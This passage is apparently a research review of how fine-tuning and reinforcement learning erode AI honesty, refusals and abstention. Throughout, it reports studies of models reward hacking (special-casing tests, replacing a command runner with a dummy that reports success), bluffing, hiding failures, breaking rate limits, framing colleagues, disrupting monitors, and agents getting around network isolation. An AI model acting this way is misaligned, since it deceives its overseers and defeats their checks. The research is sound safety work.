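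The two studies therefore agree about SFT, as both find s1.1-32B far more harmful than the model it came from. They disagree about reinforcement learning, where UniReason's loss is many times larger than any in the table. Part of the gap may come from the grading, because Yong and Bach counted an answer as harmful if it contained even one useful detail, whereas the classifier that Cho and colleagues used ignored vague or very short answers. UniReason's starting model is also uncertain. Yong and Bach give it only as Qwen3, a family that includes both raw pretrained and finished models, and a raw model would have had fewer refusals to lose.

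Yong and Bach found that, in their chains of thought, models often invented an innocent reason for a harmful request, such as that the user might be a security professional, and then helped. In more than 85% of these cases, the model had correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. Three of the reasoning models also answered correctly 95% to 99% of the time when asked directly whether the prompts were safe. The models could still recognise harm but largely no longer acted on that recognition. Invented reasons accompanied between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so they don't explain all of them.

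To check whether the excuses mattered, Yong and Bach identified one pattern of activity in s1.1-7B that tracked willingness to comply and another that tracked how harmful a request seemed to the model. A sentence making an excuse raised the compliance pattern by 3.1 units on average and lowered the harmfulness pattern by 2.9. When they had the model rewrite that sentence without an excuse, neither changed much. But even before s1.1-7B wrote any reasoning, training had made it more inclined to comply than its starting model.

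These excuses were in plain English. The moral convention had largely failed while the reasoning stayed readable, so a developer monitoring readability for early warning would have missed the problem, though reading the reasoning for its content would have revealed it immediately.

In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) also used SFT, training a small set of added weights in eight models. The share of harmful requests that a model answered harmfully rose on average by about one percentage point after training on either arithmetic or a set of 500 mixed problems, and by about five points after training on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. These changes are much smaller than those Yong and Bach found, and several of the models became safer.

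Yan and colleagues then kept the GSM8K stories but replaced each question with one that the model could answer by copying a phrase from the story. Harmfulness changed by an average of −0.05 points with these questions, compared with +5.27 with the original ones. They conclude that learning to reason causes more of the harm than exposure to the text does. Results varied widely between models, though, and two Mistral models became 7 and 13 points more harmful after the copying task alone, which means that much of their loss of safety had nothing to do with reasoning. The quality of the worked solutions also mattered. After training on long solutions edited to remove careless shortcuts in the reasoning, five of the eight models became safer than they were originally.

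Yan and colleagues also ran a test that involved no training. Qwen3 models let the user switch the chain of thought on or off, and all four they tested were more harmful with it on. The 32-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers to 23.1% of requests with reasoning and 7.6% without. Comparing an ordinary model with a reasoning model built from it therefore mixes the effect of training on the weights with the effect of writing out reasoning on the answers. Writing out reasoning may account for some of the loss that Yong and Bach measured.

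### Admitting ignorance

Saying "I don't know" resembles the coding agent's honest report more than refusal does, because the model admits a shortcoming. Researchers call it abstention when a model declines to answer a question that has no answer or that it can't answer.

The cleanest before-and-after comparison is in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of 20 datasets that test whether models abstain when they should. It includes results for the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. SFT and preference tuning mostly made the models better at abstaining. RLVR on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check then made them worse. Training by imitation had a similar effect on s1.1-32B and a model distilled from R1, which both abstained less often than the models they came from, even on mathematics and science questions.

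The reward discouraged admitting ignorance, so this is not simply the erosion of an unrewarded habit. On a solvable problem, "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess may be right. If a guess has a 10% chance of being correct, admitting ignorance instead lowers the average score by a tenth of a point. Training only on solvable problems therefore favors guessing over abstaining, and the effect carries over to questions that can't be solved.

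In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition problems, and told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. On a set of unanswerable word problems, one Qwen model gave that reply 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. All four models abstained less on all three sets of unanswerable questions.

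Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. The same Qwen model abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems after this training. On unanswerable factual questions, which were very unlike its training data, it abstained 99% of the time, compared with 9% after ordinary training. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90% to 85%. The 99% may overstate the method's success, because all the answerable questions in the evaluation came from mathematics and physics. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored just as well.

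Answering more often isn't always a moral loss, either. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counted the factual questions that models left unanswered. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered and R1 left 81. But on the questions both attempted, R1 was right more often (34.6% against 27.5%) and its confidence matched its accuracy better. On the extra questions R1 attempted, its accuracy was only modest. Among Qwen models with 14 billion weights, an ordinary version left 1,136 questions unanswered, a version trained by SFT on R1's reasoning left 102, and one trained by reinforcement learning left 103. So whether a model is trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning seems to matter much less for abstention than for refusals.

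Stated confidence changes in a similar way. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that a Qwen3 model became more overconfident during RLVR on mathematics, with one measure of overconfidence rising from 0.312 to 0.362. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) compares rewarding correctness alone with rewarding both correctness and accurate confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reproduces that paper's figures for calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

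| | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained task, before | 39.7% | 0.53 |
| Trained task, after RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| Six other tasks, before | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Six other tasks, after RLVR | 53.9% | 0.46 |

After RLVR, the model claimed near certainty almost every time, which explains why its calibration seems to improve on the trained task and worsen elsewhere. A model that always claims certainty has a calibration error equal to its error rate, which is 0.37 for the trained task and 0.46 for the others. Before RLVR, the model's stated confidence was only a little lower and barely indicated which answers were right, so there was not much honesty about uncertainty to lose. Adding a reward for accurate confidence reduced calibration error to 0.03 on the trained task and 0.21 on the others, with little or no loss of accuracy.

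Here too, the models often seem to recognise the problem and answer anyway. According to *AbstentionBench*, reasoning models expressed more uncertainty in their chains of thought but still gave definite final answers. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models identify missing information early in their reasoning. In these cases the readable chain of thought disclosed more about the problem than the answer the user received.

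### R1's moral reasoning

Few studies measure other moral conduct before and after training. None of the training experiments above tracks whether a model treats people fairly or reports a failed task honestly.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning, reports the model's scores on the Defining Issues Test, a measure of moral judgement that psychologists designed for people. Test-takers read moral dilemmas and choose which considerations matter most in deciding them. R1 scored 35 in English and 29 in Chinese, against about 56 and 49 for GPT-4. This difference doesn't show that outcome training lowered R1's score, because GPT-4 is another company's model with different training throughout. A comparison with DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's pretraining, would be more useful, but the study gives no score for V3.

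The test also measures how someone reasons about morality, not whether they keep moral conventions. It gives higher scores to those who reason from general principles such as justice than to those who appeal to rules, laws and what others expect. Someone who always admits a failed test because that is what decent colleagues do could score poorly. R1's low score is therefore compatible with following moral conventions closely.

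### Do refusals measure a moral convention?

Most of the evidence in these experiments concerns refusals, which are an awkward proxy for habits learned from human text because developers mostly train refusals directly. In *AlphaAlign* (2025), for instance, a program checks whether the model refused and rewards it if that matches the request's label as harmful or harmless. Pretraining data does contain examples of people declining to help with crimes, but a model's refusals may reflect direct training far more than anything it learned from pretraining.

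The rates Cho and colleagues published give a rough idea of how much each stage contributes. Qwen2.5-7B, with pretraining alone, gave harmful responses to 26% of the BeaverTails prompts, and the Instruct version to 14%. This suggests that much of the harmless conduct was there before any refusal training. But the classifier counts any response without clear harmful content as harmless, even a rambling or useless one, so incompetence may partly explain the pretrained model's score.

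It is unclear whether this objection implies a smaller or larger danger to honesty. If refusal is a shallow behaviour added late in training, it may be easier to lose than a convention found throughout trillions of words of human text, and the losses after SFT would then overstate the danger to honesty. But developers train refusals deliberately and test them before release, which they seldom do for small acts of candour, so candour could be easier to lose.

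Yong and Bach's reasoning models could still identify harmful requests, an ability that plausibly comes from pretraining. They lost the step from recognising harm to declining, which refusal training teaches. An agent's admission of a failed test doesn't depend on such a step if the agent is imitating programmers who write that way. This suggests that a fall in refusals is reasonable evidence about conduct that developers have trained in, but weak evidence about conduct that models absorbed from human text.

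### The likely route

Undirected drift should increase refusals in some runs and reduce them in others. The three Instruct models trained with RLVR all became slightly more harmful, which may reflect weak spillover, though three small changes in one direction could easily be chance. The losses after SFT are too large and consistent for drift. Spillover is the best explanation for them, and Yan and colleagues found evidence for a possible mechanism. The neurons most important for safe behaviour changed more during mathematics training than comparison neurons did, and models lost more of their safety training where changes related to safety and to mathematics overlapped in the same neurons.

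Sullivan and Koller's limit on drift under SFT covers moral conduct only if the demonstrations include it, so imitation is not always the safer method it was supposed to be. Worked mathematics solutions contain no harmful requests, and a model can fit them perfectly while losing its refusals. When Yong and Bach added 50 examples of careful reasoning about harmful requests to the 1,000 used to train s1.1-7B, its rate of harmful answers was 4.9% instead of 80.2%, with no loss in reasoning ability. In about 37% of its safe responses, the chain of thought still contained an excuse for complying, but the model refused.

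Abstention fell mainly because training rewarded guessing over admitting ignorance. None of these results therefore requires a habit to fade simply because nothing rewards it, which is the explanation the argument in premises relies on. The reinforcement learning evidence is also limited because the runs were short. Cho and colleagues stopped theirs early, and a weak but steady spillover would grow with further training. Their 32-billion-parameter model became four points more harmful in a run that barely improved its mathematics, and they did not test whether a longer run would have made it more harmful still.

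## Training evidence where breaking a moral convention pays

Some training runs give a model more reward if it cheats, bluffs or conceals a failure. Training then pushes against the habit of honesty, whereas a grader that ignores the model's reasoning only leaves that reasoning free to drift.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task, where honest work succeeds 60% of the time and cheating always succeeds. If two of the eight attempts cheat, the group's expected average score is 0.7. A cheating attempt scores 0.3 above that average, and an honest attempt is expected to score 0.1 below it, so training makes cheating more likely. This effect does not occur in a group where no attempt cheats.

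### When a model learns to bluff

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) aim to predict when this pressure overcomes an honest habit. In one of their tasks, a model reads a short Python function and judges whether it is correct. If the model answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, and a program checks that input. Tests can't prove that a function has no faults, so the answer "correct" goes unchecked and always earns the reward, even when the function is faulty and the answer is a bluff.

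Let b be the reward for answering "correct", r the reward for a valid counterexample, and p the share of the model's counterexamples that are valid before reinforcement learning starts. On a faulty function, an honest attempt at a counterexample earns p × r on average, and bluffing by answering "correct" earns b. As a basic rule, the model stays honest if pr/b is greater than 1. One of the code models had p = 0.735, so if a bluff earns one point, a valid counterexample has to earn more than 1.36.

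Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven conditions, with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights. Besides the code task, they used logic puzzles in which the model judges whether a statement follows from given rules. They deliberately rewarded unproved claims that the statement follows, which recreates the problem with "correct" in a setting where a program can check everything. They also used school mathematics with a guaranteed reward for "I don't know", where the dishonest habit is to say this when the model could have found the answer.

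| Task and starting model | p | Every run collapsed at pr/b = | Every run stayed honest at pr/b = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, proofs two levels deep | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, after extra training on valid proofs | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, proofs three levels deep | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after extra training on valid proofs | 0.77 | no collapse seen | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen model | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
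| Code, Phi model | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. In the runs that collapsed at the ratios shown, the share of honest answers ended at 3% or less. The logic model with two-level proofs was honest 99% of the time before training, so a habit it almost never broke could disappear within 100 steps. If the reward had not depended on honesty, the plain policy gradient would barely have changed how often the model was honest.

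Some runs stayed honest slightly below the threshold because p changes during training. The checker rewards only valid attempts, so the model gets better at producing them. If its success rate rises far enough before bluffs replace the honest attempts, honesty recovers. To isolate this effect, Bottman and Oblomkov also ran a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start but no extra reward for improvement. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the runs with the checker ended honest, while all nine lottery runs collapsed. For one set of runs, they forecast in advance that each of three runs with the checker had a 4% to 13% chance of recovery. None recovered fully, although all three had regained some honesty by the end.

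Spillover also affects the outcome, because the training set includes correct functions and learning to answer "correct" on those makes the model more likely to say it about faulty ones. At a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen model identified 26% of faulty functions after ten steps, compared with 92% when it trained on faulty functions alone. The code models' honesty fell nearly to zero at this ratio and was still recovering when training ended. Stopping early would have produced a model that bluffs, even though the reward favours honesty in the long run. When the reward for honesty was much larger, at a ratio of 3, both code models made the opposite error and called about half of the correct functions buggy.

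The collapsed models could apparently still tell the cases apart. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to predict from the logic model's internal activity whether a statement follows from the rules. In ten collapsed models, it still ranked a random pair of cases correctly 92% to 99% of the time. But the scores for the bluffed cases had shifted so far that the classifier's original cut-off misclassified most of them.

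The evidence supports the rule better as a warning than as an exact threshold. Most of the ratios in the table come from one or two runs, and the threshold for the code models could be anywhere between 0.95 and 2.

The coding agent earns the same point for special-casing the twelfth test as for repairing the software. Since r equals b, the ratio is the agent's chance of honest success, which is below 1 on any task it sometimes fails. If the same comparison holds here, an agent that tries the cheat often enough for training to reinforce it will come to prefer it. Training can put similar pressure on how the agent reports its own failure. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a training game in which models answered a question and then stated whether their answer was right. When audits were infrequent, the models learned to claim success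 whether or not they were right.

### More work done by breaking the rules

These rewards give credit for claims that nobody has checked, but a reward that accurately measures useful work can also favour misconduct. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on simulated workplace tasks. In one task, the agent completes computing jobs using its own capacity and an outside service. Its instructions limit the number of requests it may send to that service, but the software doesn't enforce the limit, and extra requests get more jobs done. Shen confirmed that the agent could complete every task within the rules, and that some forbidden approach scored higher than any permitted one.

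Before training, 12.5% of attempts broke the limit and outscored every permitted strategy. After training on the task reward alone, 70.8% did, and the measure of completed work rose from 0.675 to 0.908. The agent also completed more work when its instructions allowed extra requests, so a developer who checked only completed work would have seen steady progress. On a software repair task, by contrast, the reported score approached its maximum while the repairs got worse.

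According to Shen, obedience becomes the better policy once the penalty for a violation exceeds the gap between the best forbidden score and the best permitted one. Shen subtracted one point for any violation during an attempt. An agent trained this way from the start committed no profitable violations in 48 attempts, though it still broke a rule in 8.3% of them, and it used extra requests when it had permission. The threshold determines which policy is best, but not how quickly training reaches it. When Shen applied the penalty to agents that had already learned to break the rules, their behavior only partly reverted. The simulated environment also recorded every violation, which few real graders can do.

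The agent learned to break rules more slowly when only a quarter of its training tasks rewarded doing so, but it still learned. Its rate of profitable violations was 18.8% at a stage where training only on tasks that rewarded violations had produced 81.3%. With the mixed tasks, the rate reached 97.9% after 128 updates.

Both good and bad habits carried over to tasks with different rules. The evidence for bad habits consists of individual cases, such as an agent trained on resource limits that later used forbidden test data in a statistics exercise from an outside benchmark. On 32 new tasks whose rules about evidence changed partway through, an agent trained with the penalty finished without a violation 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for one trained on task reward alone.

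### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Using forbidden data resembles what Shen's agent had already learned, because both are kinds of cheating. In emergent misalignment, misconduct spreads to behavior much less like what the model learned. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original finding, in which models that had learned by imitation to write insecure code went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that misconduct could spread in a similar way in a model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning.

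Anthropic used coding tasks from its own production training whose tests could be fooled in known ways, such as ending the program with a success code before the tests ran. The models learned about these cheats beforehand from the prompt or from synthetic documents. Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that the models then misbehaved strongly and consistently across all of Anthropic's evaluations, which covered sabotage, cooperation with malicious people and pretending to share the developer's aims.

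Outsiders have no access to Claude's weights or Anthropic's training tasks, so in 2026 Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models on programming-contest problems that could be cheated in three ways. In one version, the prompt described the cheats and told the model not to use them. In another, the team first trained each model on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the cheats.

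With the prompt, all four models learned to cheat at most settings. With the documents alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Wider misconduct was much less consistent. In one documents run, the smaller Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials testing for that behaviour, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of a standard set of open questions. With a different random seed, it framed the colleague in 39% of trials. Cheating may not have caused all of the misconduct. In the larger Olmo model, the documents raised misconduct before any reinforcement learning. The smaller one drifted slightly towards misconduct even in a comparison run where the cheats didn't work.

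Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on varied coding tasks with many different loopholes. Both models found cheats without being told about them. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and it learned to replace the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, including a chess match against a strong engine, but unevenly. They often tried the first exploit that came up and then stopped. Their scores on Anthropic's six misconduct tests stayed around zero, except on one test that Kimi had already sometimes failed before training.

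| | Anthropic | Golechha and colleagues | Yudelson and Ivanov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of the cheats beforehand | Yes, from prompt or documents | Yes, from prompt or documents | No |
| Tasks | Anthropic's production coding tasks | Contest problems with three cheats | Varied coding tasks with many cheats |
| Learned to cheat | Yes | Yes, except GPT-OSS with documents alone | Yes |
| Wider misconduct | Strong on every test | Uneven, mostly framing a colleague and disrupting a monitor | Almost none |

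No single difference between the designs explains these results. Models that knew about the cheats misbehaved more widely, and Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that synthetic documents may teach a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait, possibly that of a malicious character. But the prompted versions produced misconduct without any documents. The choice of models doesn't fully explain the results either, since both Kimi and GPT-OSS became broadly misaligned when trained to imitate bad examples. Anthropic's tasks were probably the most realistic and produced the most misconduct, but contest problems with three easily memorised cheats produced more than Yudelson and Ivanov's varied tasks did. Yudelson and Ivanov's training may also have been too weak. They had to discard the end of the GPT-OSS run because the model had begun to write random tokens.

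A commenter on their post says that several private attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning failed and so were not published. If so, cheating leads to broader misalignment less readily than the published studies suggest. Even the tendency to go from one exploit to another varies between models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that after fine-tuning on some exploits, GPT-OSS models used unfamiliar ones more often whether or not they were asked to, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

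### Permission to cheat

Anthropic prevented much of the wider misconduct by changing the training prompt, a method called inoculation prompting. During training, the developer adds an instruction that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, then removes it before deployment. Dubiński and colleagues report that this reduced emergent misalignment in Anthropic's reinforcement learning runs by 75% to 90%.

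Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method in imitation experiments. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When they removed the instruction, the model still wrote insecure code but showed far less of the broader misconduct. A similar instruction that mentioned writing code but not the errors did not reduce the misconduct, so the instruction's meaning mattered. They propose that a suitable instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so the model can fit them with a smaller change to its general behaviour.

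If this is right, misconduct spreads partly because of what a breach implies about the person who commits it. In human text, someone who secretly plants faults in a customer's code is probably dishonest in other ways, and a model can fit such examples by becoming more like that person. Someone who writes faulty code on request need not be dishonest, even though the code and any reward for it can be identical. So a habit can erode because of the associations that a rewarded breach has in human text. The argument in premises relies on a different mechanism, the lack of reward.

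Other results fit this account less well. Golechha and colleagues compared six training prompts and found that inoculation prompts led to the most misconduct on two tests, the reverse of what Anthropic reported, though they call these results unclear. Yudelson and Ivanov tried the opposite. After a model had learned to cheat, they added emphatic warnings that cheating was terrible. On this account, cheating despite such a warning should imply a worse character. The model cheated less for a while and then resumed cheating, but after about 50 steps its wider conduct had hardly changed. This is a weak test, because the warning came late and the model's output never mentioned it.

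Inoculation may also confine misconduct to particular prompts. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models trained by RLVR cheated almost every time when the prompt pointed to a loophole, and almost never without that sentence. Dubiński and colleagues used imitation to train GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly under an instruction to do so. When they restored the instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of unrelated questions if another model had written the training examples, and to 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself, a setup closer to reinforcement learning. In another of their experiments, even an instruction with the opposite meaning brought back a persona that inoculation had suppressed.

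It is hard to tell from a prompt's wording whether it will revive suppressed behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that a prompt revives more of the behaviour when the model's internal activity under it is closer to its activity under the training prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar weakness when the training cue is an invented word. Ordinary safety training can also leave misconduct that appears only in some settings. Dubiński and colleagues note that in Anthropic's study, such training removed misconduct from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the model worked as an agent. Standard questions, including those on which Yudelson and Ivanov found a low rate, may therefore miss misconduct that appears only in work resembling the training tasks.

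### Does unreadable language spread too?

A change of language can spread from one subject to another. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model then answered general questions the same way. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. This inoculation can thus limit the spread of a change of language as well as of misconduct.

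However, this is a single habit spreading to new subjects. The counterpart to emergent misalignment would be a model that learned one oddity, such as repeating a word, and then began to drop grammar, mix languages and give words private meanings. Testing for this would require training a model on one kind of unreadability and checking for the others, which none of these studies did.

DeepSeek V3.2's shorthand may be a partial counterpart. If the model is imitating hasty human notes, as 1a3orn argues, then it learned from text in which missing verbs, clipped words and typing errors occur together. A length penalty might favour only the missing words but make the errors more common too. The habits would spread by association, as misconduct seems to, but the result would be careless writing.

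Training a model on harmless but odd answers can even lead to misconduct. Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it then gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. If training on strange prose had the same effect as training on unpopular tastes, a loss of readability could itself damage conduct. This remains speculation because they didn't test strange prose, and they trained only by imitation, not by outcome reward.

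The UK reproduction allows a more direct comparison of reasoning and conduct. When Golechha and colleagues added a KL penalty, two Olmo models still learned to cheat, but their reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. The way the penalty is calculated had already made this a possible outcome. Wider misconduct was also less common with the penalty. The team compared only a few runs and makes no firm claim about the cause. A monitor that checks for unreadable text would miss this kind of reasoning, which is fluent but conceals the cheating.

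### Cheating by released models in 2026

Released models also cheat, sometimes enough to spoil a measurement. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the horizon at about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, according to R&D World, and METR considered none of the figures robust. Developers have also reported agents that exceeded their permitted scope. Shen describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which agents looking for solutions to their tasks got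 around network isolation and reached other organisations' systems. We would expect such cases if training had rewarded breaches, but they can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because outsiders have no copy of the same model without it to compare. Each new model also differs from its predecessors in pretraining, ability and tools. A more capable model may exploit a loophole that a weaker one, just as inclined to cheat, would miss.

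## Whether grading and usefulness protect moral conventions

The coding agent earns reward by special-casing a test because its grader checks only the test results. But most developers also reward good conduct directly at some stage of training, and they less often do the same for readable reasoning. Some moral conventions also help a model earn outcome reward. Either fact could preserve a moral convention in a model whose reasoning has become hard to read, and both cast doubt on the premise that training rewards neither moral conventions nor readable reasoning.

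### How developers grade conduct

Anthropic bases much of this training on a published document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. According to *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations and responses, and to rank possible responses. Anthropic can then train later versions of Claude on the results. An interview with Askell in *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026) covers the constitution's use in both supervised learning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic may also add guidelines on particular matters, such as medical advice and cybersecurity.

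Developers can turn such principles into a reward with a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring a response. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the process. The constitution states general principles in advance, and a generator turns them into criteria for each request. A judge, often another language model, scores the response on each criterion separately. The training program then combines the scores into a reward, typically with a KL penalty. For the coding agent, the principle of honesty might become the criterion "the final message states which tests failed". Hiding a failure would then lower the reward, and training could strengthen the habit of reporting failures even if the grader missed many cases.

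*AlphaAlign* shows that a grader may need to check very little. It rewards a model for refusing requests labelled harmful and not refusing those labelled harmless. A program detects refusals by searching the final answer for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I can't comply". A second model scores the helpfulness of answers to harmless requests, and only answers that score above their group's average earn extra reward. No grader judges the content of the reasoning before the answer.

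This simple reward worked within 200 training steps. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters complied with 31.6% of one set of disguised harmful requests before training and 6.4% afterwards. It also became slightly less likely to refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. But the evaluation checked for refusals before applying a separate safety classifier, so it probably would have missed harmful content in the model's reasoning when the model went on to refuse.

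An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, rewarded moral decisions instead of refusals. They gave a 4-billion-weight Qwen model dilemmas with two possible actions, and trained it separately on three ethical frameworks: utilitarian (produce the most good), deontological (do one's duty) and virtue ethics (act as a good person would). Another language model had labelled the action that each framework favours. The model gained 3 points for choosing that action, lost 1 for choosing the other, and lost 3 for an unclear decision. It also gained 0.3 points for each of the framework's keywords in its reasoning, up to 2 points.

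On 50 unseen dilemmas, the utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. These scores overstate how well the method works. The formula magnifies small differences between the frameworks, so the scores are not shares of decisions, and An and Du reported the best score each model reached on those 50 dilemmas during training.

The experiment still shows that a reward can quickly shift a model's moral choices in whatever direction the designer picks. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian label favours killing him and the other two favour sparing him, so the same method would train models to make opposite choices depending on the label used.

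The model already leaned towards virtue ethics before this training, with a score of 0.586, but rewarding virtue ethics lowered that score on the unseen dilemmas. An and Du suggest that the existing preference made further training ineffective, which explains the lack of a gain better than it explains a fall. The fall may be noise, since the test used a single short run and 50 dilemmas, but it is a reason not to assume that rewarding a moral habit on some cases will preserve it on others.

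### What a grader misses

A grader can reward only the evidence of good conduct it receives. Suppose the agent special-cases the twelfth test and reports that all twelve pass. A grader that reads only the message will find it clear, polite and literally true. To catch the cheat, the grader would also have to read and understand the code.

Rubric grading can also fail to penalise hiding a failure. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses criteria drawn partly from Claude's constitution and has a judge score every response on every criterion. The judge normally gives zero, the lowest level, if the response lacks the behaviour or the conversation gave no occasion for it. On a criterion such as "admits its failures", an agent that hides a failure from the judge gets the same zero as an agent with nothing to admit, and an agent that makes a show of confessing trivial faults may score higher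 than both. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), among other papers, studies how models exploit rubric rewards.

A model can also learn which situations graders check. During training, OpenAI's o3 wrote more and more about "watchers" that might be scoring it. In Anthropic's study of reward hacking, ordinary safety training improved conduct mainly in chat-like settings, and much of the misconduct in agent work remained.

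In *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic trained models on cases very different from the scenario it used for evaluation. If conduct still improves in that scenario, the improvement is more likely to extend to situations that no evaluation covers. Anthropic settled on training cases in which a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. Examples of good conduct helped, and examples that also displayed admirable reasoning helped more. But this was supervised learning, which protected conduct with more imitation, so the result provides little evidence about whether a grader can protect it too.

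Graders sometimes reward reasoning as well as conduct. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, and Anthropic's graders saw some of Claude's reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses a similar accident in the training of recent OpenAI models. An and Du's keyword reward favors particular words in the reasoning. The two habits therefore differ in degree, because developers grade conduct more often, and mostly on purpose.

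They also grade refusals far more than candour, which is harder to judge. For example, a grader must know that a test failed to tell whether an agent was candid about it. If grading is what protects a moral convention, refusals should hold up better than candour in long runs of outcome reward, and good behaviour should hold up better in a chat than in the middle of a long task.

### Conventions that help to earn the reward

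Outcome reward reinforces a convention, even without a separate grader for it, when following the convention helps the model reach the result. For example, an agent that checks its code before submitting will pass more tests, and one that keeps false notes about which files it has changed will later mislead itself.

Other conventions are useful only when a second party is involved. Breaking a promise has no consequences for the model unless the partner notices, remembers and can respond. Admitting a failure can help if a colleague reads the admission in time to fix the problem, but an admission in the final message comes too late to change any test result.

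| Convention | Outcome reward favours it when | It stops paying when |
|---|---|---|
| Checking one's work | the tests would catch the error | the tests would miss the error |
| Keeping accurate notes | the agent needs the notes later in the task | only other people will need them |
| Keeping a promise | the partner remembers and can respond | the dealings are over |
| Admitting a failure | someone can help before the scoring | the grader only runs the tests |

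Readable reasoning fits the same scheme. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, reasoning lost its content mainly on tasks that the model could do without it. So usefulness doesn't clearly separate moral conventions from readable reasoning, since both are useful in some tasks and not in others. The coding agent's final admission is among the least useful conventions in the table.

### Cooperation among agents trained on their own payoffs

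The best evidence on conventions that need a partner comes from Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They trained pairs of language-model agents on three repeated games, rewarding each agent with its own payoff. In each game, a player gains by being greedy, but both players lose if both are greedy. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognise it. Every model cooperated some of the time at the start of training on that game, then moved towards always playing greedily. In the other two games, every model family they tried also ended up playing greedily.

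The third game, Trust-and-Split, also tests honesty. Two players divide ten coins, and each privately holds rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages, then state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the coins are split in proportion to their requests. They do best by telling the truth about their hands and letting the winner take all ten coins, which averages 50 points each over many rounds. After ordinary training, both players asked for all ten coins every time, so they got five each and averaged 27.5 points.

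Even so, these greedy agents still told each other their hands truthfully. A lie would have gained them nothing, because the partner asked for everything whatever it heard. Piche and colleagues then trained an agent against a fixed copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which responded to what it was told. After about 50 training steps, the agent was exploiting the fixed model, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins. These observations come from sample games, without a count of lies, but they closely match the earlier analysis of reward, since honesty gave way only where lying increased the agent's reward.

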